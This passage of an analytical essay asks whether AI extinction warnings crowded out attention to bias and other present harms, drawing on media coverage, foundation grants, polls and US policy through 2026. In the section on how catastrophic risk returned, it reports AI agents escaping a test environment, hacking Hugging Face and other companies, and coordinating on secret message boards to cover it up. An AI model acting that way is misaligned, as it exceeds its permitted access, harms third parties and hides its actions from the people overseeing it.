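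Extinction clearly didn't dominate the news in those years, but a single average over almost three years can't show whether it took space from other harms. A few weeks of very heavy coverage in May and June 2023, when senators were deciding what to do about AI, would barely change that average. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside, and it misses many of the subscription papers that officials read. It ends well before the AI agent incidents of 2026, so existential risk's share of coverage may be higher now.

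### Who got grants

The two sides get most of their money from different donors, so a dollar that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to Horizon probably would not otherwise have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League. Displacement is more likely at foundations that might support either cause, or that funded work on bias and are then persuaded to worry about extinction.

The AI governance researcher looked up grants from Ford and MacArthur, two of the main funders of AI ethics groups:

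| Funder and recipient | Before 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.21 million (2019), $0.20 million (2020), $0.57 million over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.50 million over two years |
| Ford to Gebru's institute | $1.00 million over three years (2021) | $1.10 million over two years |
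| MacArthur to Gebru's institute | $1.00 million over two years (2021) | None listed |
| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30 million (2021) | None listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years (2021) | $0.35 million over two years |

Ford's funding for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant to about $443,000 a year under its 2023 grant. Gebru's institute received an average of $833,000 a year from the two foundations' 2021 grants while both were running, and an average of $550,000 a year from its new Ford grant. The list of grants may be incomplete, and foundations often give more to launch an organization than to maintain it, so the lower figure isn't evidence that concern about extinction reduced the institute's funding. Ford made its new grants to both groups in August 2023, only a few months after the extinction warnings,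 and foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities.

On November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for reducing AI's harms and promoting its responsible use, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given CSET. But MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the foundations as "already investing" the money, so much of it wasn't new. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* lists priorities that include workers' power, civil rights and holding companies accountable for bias.

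In 2025 six of those ten foundations joined four others in Humanity AI, which promises $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the initiative's five subjects as democracy, education, culture, labor and security, and security includes both automated credit decisions and driverless cars. Grants to protect artists' copyright and grants to investigate hiring software both count toward the $500 million.

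Part of the money goes through a shared fund, which announced its first grants in May 2026. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) puts these grants at $8 million, with another $10 million set aside for an open call. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the AI Now Institute received $500,000 for policy work on AI's effects on labor, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology received $500,000 for civil rights work. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* notes that Gebru's institute was also among the first recipients.

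The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists a separate grant to AI Now, four times as large, to expand its work on national security and AI. AI Now may well spend it criticizing military uses of AI. Still, a leading critic's total funding can grow while its funders pull it toward security and away from topics such as workplace monitoring, and annual totals would not show that shift. A group's records of which projects it proposed, and which ones funders turned down in favor of catastrophic risk, would be much better evidence.

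### What the public worried about in 2026

By September 2026, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between September 13 and 15, just after several AI executives had called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. About half thought the executives believed their own warnings, while 26% held a view close to Gebru's, that the warnings are marketing.

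Worry about present harms was just as common. In a Pew survey that June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. In an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). An October AP-NORC poll found concern about jobs in both parties, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

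Worry about one AI risk doesn't seem to have replaced worry about another. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals are also the critics' most likely supporters, so if worry about extinction had displaced worry about bias, it should have happened among them. But the polls didn't follow the same people over time, so we can't tell from them whether it did.

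Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked AI agents doing harm on their own. This counts against the view that the public is fixated on an AI takeover, but it doesn't favor the critics either, since people using AI to do harm could mean a terrorist with a virus or an employer with biased software.

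### From attention and money to officials' work

Widespread fear of AI can still give a senator little reason to act if few voters treat AI as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The September warnings may have raised that 6%. Until voters rank AI near the top, though, officials can choose which of its dangers to work on without much fear of losing votes, which leaves more room for staff and advisers to influence them. Schiff's finding that experts mostly drove the early federal AI agenda is consistent with this.

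Grants are also only indirectly connected to official work. AI Now's $500,000 would cover the salaries of almost four standard Horizon fellows for a year, but its researchers would still work outside Congress, so equal funding for the two sides wouldn't mean equal influence.

The government's agenda can also shape grants. The foundations behind the $200 million, for example, said they were aligning their grants with priorities that Vice President Harris had set out the same day. Foundations may also give more to a cause because they think officials are neglecting it. If concern about extinction had pushed bias off the government's agenda in 2023, foundations might have responded by giving more to groups that work on bias.

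## What happened after January 2025, when the US government turned against both camps

On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump's appointees replaced the White House officials who had accepted RAND's drafts and hired from CSET. The change is a rough natural test of the critics' argument. If people worried about catastrophe had been keeping present harms off the government's agenda, those harms should have returned to the agenda once those people lost their influence.

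The critics' issues, such as biased software, mostly didn't return to the government's agenda after January 2025. This is weak evidence against the critics' argument, because the new government opposed both agendas. The argument predicts a recovery only if officials would otherwise have wanted to work on biased software, and Trump's appointees regarded that work as left-wing ideology. The network of catastrophic-risk staff hadn't disappeared either, since Horizon was still recruiting fellows in 2026.

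So we can use the record to judge whether work on present harms had other opponents strong enough to push it off the agenda, but not what a sympathetic government would have done without the network.

### What the new government repealed

In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The first complaint fits the order's reporting rules for large models, and the second fits its sections on civil rights. Trump repealed the whole order on his first day in office, so both camps lost. Developers no longer had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and agencies could drop any unfinished work on discrimination, labor and privacy. Three days later Trump signed a new order directing officials to undo earlier actions that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. It called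 for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

Work on present harms probably lost more from two orders that weren't about AI and didn't depend on anyone believing in an AI takeover. On January 21 Trump revoked a 1965 order that had barred federal contractors from discriminating, which was the basis for the Labor Department's guidance on AI in contractors' hiring. In April he told agencies to rely as little as possible on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it hurts one group more than another, even if nobody meant it to. He justified this by saying the doctrine pushes employers to consider race instead of merit. Disparate impact is the most natural way to challenge biased hiring software, because it's hard to prove that anyone intended a program to discriminate.

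### Fairness, agency software and the safety institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement. In the old version, NIST had asked partners to help find and fix models that discriminated by race, sex, age or wealth. In the new one, it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias, for the sake of "human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The change removed terms used by both camps, as well as the work on discrimination that concerned the ethics critics.

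In April the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's memo on agencies' own use of AI with M-25-21, saying it wanted to remove bureaucratic restrictions. The new memo kept more protections against present harms than one might expect. Agencies still had to assess, test and monitor any AI that was a main basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights or safety. They also had to stop using systems that fell short and give the people affected a way to appeal. But agencies got a year to comply, and the memo dropped the instructions to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out. The safety side lost little, since neither memo had much to do with catastrophic risk.

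In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also told the center to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the administration backed research on making AI easier to understand and control, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk.

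This part of the record best supports the critics' case. Work on catastrophic risk lost its name and its one binding federal rule, but the part that interests security officials survived under a hostile government. Work on bias had no equivalent protection. Still, the people who removed it said they did so because they objected to the work itself, and they didn't claim to need the staff for work on bioweapons.

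### The order against state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order meant to override state AI laws. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also required the commerce secretary to identify conflicting state laws and to set conditions for states that wanted the remaining federal money for expanding internet access.

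The order singled out two kinds of law. The first would "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs", which is how the administration describes bans on algorithmic discrimination such as Colorado's, which the order criticizes by name. The second would force companies to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution. This could include the transparency laws for the largest models, which the safety side had supported. Trump said he opposed both kinds because companies that needed approval from 50 different states would lose to China.

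Congress had already refused twice to do what Trump wanted. Senators stripped a similar measure from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and the White House then failed to get one into the annual defense bill. Groups from both camps had campaigned against these measures, as had some of Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, called the idea "AI Amnesty".

On the same day as the order, the budget office issued guidance on buying AI models. According to Axios, agencies had to check whether a model followed two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Bias therefore stayed on the federal agenda, but the term now referred to chatbots giving "woke" answers rather than programs turning down Black applicants.

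### Present harms in a quiet period

Public talk of extinction had also died down by early 2026. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode from March, recalled the open letters of 2023 and the experts who had toured the world with their warnings, then added, "And then: we moved on." If the warnings had been crowding out attention to present harms, that attention now had another chance to recover.

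In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. In December Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked 14 companies that had laid off workers how many of the layoffs were due to AI. By March 2026, according to the essay *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump was embracing some regulation in response to public anger and acknowledging concerns about child safety and electricity bills. The essay is hostile to him and gives little detail, but it is probably right about his motive, since midterm elections were eight months away.

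Fake nude pictures and electricity bills upset voters in both parties. Discrimination by software divides them, and it stayed off the administration's agenda throughout the period when there was hardly any talk of extinction risk. Party politics therefore explains the difference better than competition with extinction risk for attention does.

### How catastrophic risk came back

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that outside investigators then found about 1,200 agents had planned the attack together. The agents had also used secret message boards they had built to discuss how to cover it up. Anthropic admitted that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta admitted that its agents had hacked one.

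Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or much higher.

That weekend Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. According to Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, he argued that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also argued that AI was already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage, and that only its limited abilities prevented this. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the call.

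Each step in this sequence was public, and none depended on a congressional aide. Senators could read about the hacks in the newspaper. In the spring of 2023, by contrast, officials had open letters and a new chatbot to go on but no incident of this kind, so an adviser who could explain the danger had more to add.

Safety philanthropy did matter in another way. OpenAI brought in investigators from METR, formerly ARC Evals, and Open Philanthropy had funded ARC Evals' parent organization. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. In a post that Futrelle quotes, she judged the hack to be more than halfway to a complete AI takeover. So donors had helped build an organization that could examine the hack, and one of their former employees helped the public interpret it. A critic could fairly call that influence over the agenda, though it didn't come through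 placements, and the agents would have hacked Hugging Face regardless of who wrote the report.

We don't know what Horizon's fellows did that month. Some may have briefed members of Congress or drafted bills, and Politico didn't find out where the first of them worked until the autumn of 2023. The fellows may well have shaped particular proposals, but it's hard to believe they were needed to get the subject onto the agenda.

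### The attack on effective altruism

Trump first denied the danger, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on September 14 that "the whole thing is a hoax." His officials blamed effective altruism, a movement that most voters had probably never heard of. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organizations pushing for tougher rules. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military.

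Sacks's phrase sounds a lot like the AI ethics critics' description of a rich, organized and like-minded network, but he and the critics object to different things. By late 2026, effective altruists faced a third complaint.

| Who complains | What they say is wrong | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| The Trump administration | Safety rules would slow American companies and let China win | As few binding rules as possible |
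| AI ethics critics | Talk of extinction shields companies from responsibility for harm they already do | Legal liability and stronger enforcement |
| Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* | Effective altruists are too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI | New leadership for the effort to stop the companies |

On the administration's account, the safety side threatens the AI companies, while on the critics' account it helps them. These complaints could both be partly true, because a warning can frighten investors and still make its author look responsible, but evidence for one doesn't support the other. Forlini describes the administration's attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. If the attempt succeeded, it would also hurt the critics, because it would block laws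 on AI bias along with other AI legislation.

The safety side also answered the critics' complaint. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted a higher priority for safety research. Alexander adds that the company leaders who now give these warnings were giving them before they had companies. Both points are strong evidence against the idea that the industry invented the fear to sell its products, but weaker evidence against the idea that it benefits from the fear, since companies can benefit from warnings their leaders sincerely believe.

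### The accord of September 29

Trump signed an agreement about the danger two weeks after calling it a hoax. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI also signed. Each company promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and promised to give the people in charge of those controls enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. An outside auditor would check whether the controls worked, and a board committee would read the auditor's reports.

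The government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The companies were already taking or had promised some of the measures, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. But the text said it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

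The accord is useful evidence about the influence of staff. In 2023 RAND had supplied the White House with drafts. If Mark Zuckerberg's account in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) is right, the company leaders drew up the accord's principles themselves. The administration had just named effective altruism as an enemy, so it would have been unlikely to accept drafts from that movement. Duball attributes the pressure for an agreement partly to the hacking incidents and partly to the developers' own calls to slow down, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as a response to Americans' fears.

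The September 29 steps that reporters described dealt with auditing and controlling models. None concerned present harms such as discrimination, layoffs or the monitoring of workers. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that Whittaker and AI Now's directors had once advised.

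House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that progress in AI had made the proposals of the House's bipartisan task force obsolete. The task force's report, published in December 2024, had chapters on civil rights, privacy and the workforce. His remark comes closest, of everything in the federal record after 2025, to showing catastrophic risks displacing present harms, because he set aside a plan that covered present harms on the day he welcomed one that covered runaway models. But it looks more like an excuse than a change of priorities, since his party had done little with the report's civil rights chapter in the previous 21 months and he also blamed a lack of consensus.

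The same meeting did address local damage from AI. Trump said the executives had agreed to give money to schools near their data centers or take steps to hold down energy costs. He wanted to calm opposition to data centers, which had spread through both parties without think tanks' help.

### How the present-harms groups divided

The hacks split the people who had been most skeptical of extinction talk. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, had run some of the best-known campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war. On September 14, 2026, it published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, a statement by its director, Evan Greer. Greer said nobody should trust the companies to regulate themselves, but people should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. Greer called for rules that hold companies "accountable for the harm they've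 already done, while also preventing future harm", and warned lawmakers not to undermine open source models or entrench the largest companies, which was Raji's objection to licensing in 2023.

Futrelle made a similar shift in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, telling readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The article is one writer's view, not an editorial, and it relies much more on the rogue agents than on bias or jobs.

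Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published both sides of the debate over AI risk within a week. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, explains why many on the left dismiss the warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this at length in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. After Coxon's resignation, the British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk a public relations game, and Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI would kill everyone.

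Phillips grants that earlier predictions of doom did not come true, but replies that false alarms about wolves don't prove there are no wolves. People with no stake in AI companies are worried too, such as the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. This reply works well against the claim that all the alarm is marketing, but it doesn't answer Robinson, because a threat to banks isn't a mechanism for killing everyone. Phillips more or less accepts this, and argues that people can doubt that advanced AI will cause extinction and still think it is far more dangerous than the skeptics allow.

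Six days later, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) took the opposite view. It argues that AI is already doing so much damage that nobody needs to wait for a possible catastrophe, and that people who overstate AI's abilities have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. If that's correct, exaggerated warnings can cause present harms directly, by persuading a hospital or an army that the software is more capable than it is. This argument doesn't depend on officials having limited attention, and the critics could use it more than they do.

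The AI Now Institute has changed its position least, though it doesn't deny that AI systems can be unsafe. According to the institute's *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told WIRED in November that there are real safety concerns and unsubstantiated claims about extinction. She pointed to the existing field of risk assessment, which has rigorous standards and methods. Another of its scientists, Boyan Milanov, blamed the agents' rogue behavior on companies that had not followed standard cybersecurity practice.

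On that reading, the Hugging Face hack was company negligence, which inspectors already know how to deal with. Some evidence supports this. According to Duball, The New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the security of its models months before the hack, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. But the safety side's reading can also be true. A more secure test environment would have stopped these agents, but they still did things that people had told them not to do.

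### Two assemblies

The division also produced two rival gatherings. On September 15 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to press Congress for curbs on AI. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (NPR, 2026) describes the pairing of a socialist senator with a right-wing strategist as a sign that AI was upending political alliances. The day after the assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

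On October 19, AI Now and the media group More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York. The speakers included Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan and the writer Naomi Klein. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein called the opposition to AI "a resistance to oligarch power". At the assembly, Mamdani supported a longer or wider halt to new data centers.

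Both assemblies wanted governments to restrain the same companies. Those in Washington feared that people would lose control to machines, while those in New York feared that people had already lost it to the machines' owners. Someone who holds the New York view has little reason to ally with Bannon and may not want the Future of Life Institute to define the danger.

Many groups that work on present harms joined the institute anyway. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute issued in March, displays the logos of more than 40 organizations. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, appear alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO. The AFL-CIO signed the 2023 letter that called the Bletchley Park summit a missed opportunity. The declaration doesn't display the logos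 of AI Now, Gebru's institute or the Algorithmic Justice League.

The declaration has 33 principles, which according to NPR include keeping humans in charge of AI and protecting people's agency and liberty. Its supporters also include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. A coalition that broad can agree on protecting children and workers, but it would probably struggle to agree on algorithmic discrimination, which had already fallen out of the Senate's bipartisan roadmap in 2024. If so, the allies' disagreements about race and sex could keep bias out of their joint campaigns too.

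### A ban without a section on bias

The most ambitious bill prompted by the September alarm came from two progressives, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

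None of the terms Cappelletti reports deals with biased decisions, surveillance or jobs. Critics could see this as a case of displacement, since two politicians who might have been expected to lead on those subjects devoted their most dramatic bill to extinction risk. But Sanders hadn't dropped economic issues, because in June he had introduced a separate bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the money in a public fund. No one has reported that he or Casar shelved a bill on bias to make time for the ban. Employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, but Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

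The two camps may find it easier to cooperate in court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supports the Pro-Human declaration, has joined a law firm in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. According to Duball, the lawyers argue that OpenAI broke a law against unauthorized access to computers and can't escape blame on the grounds that its agents acted on their own. Gebru has accused the companies of trying to avoid this kind of liability under existing laws.
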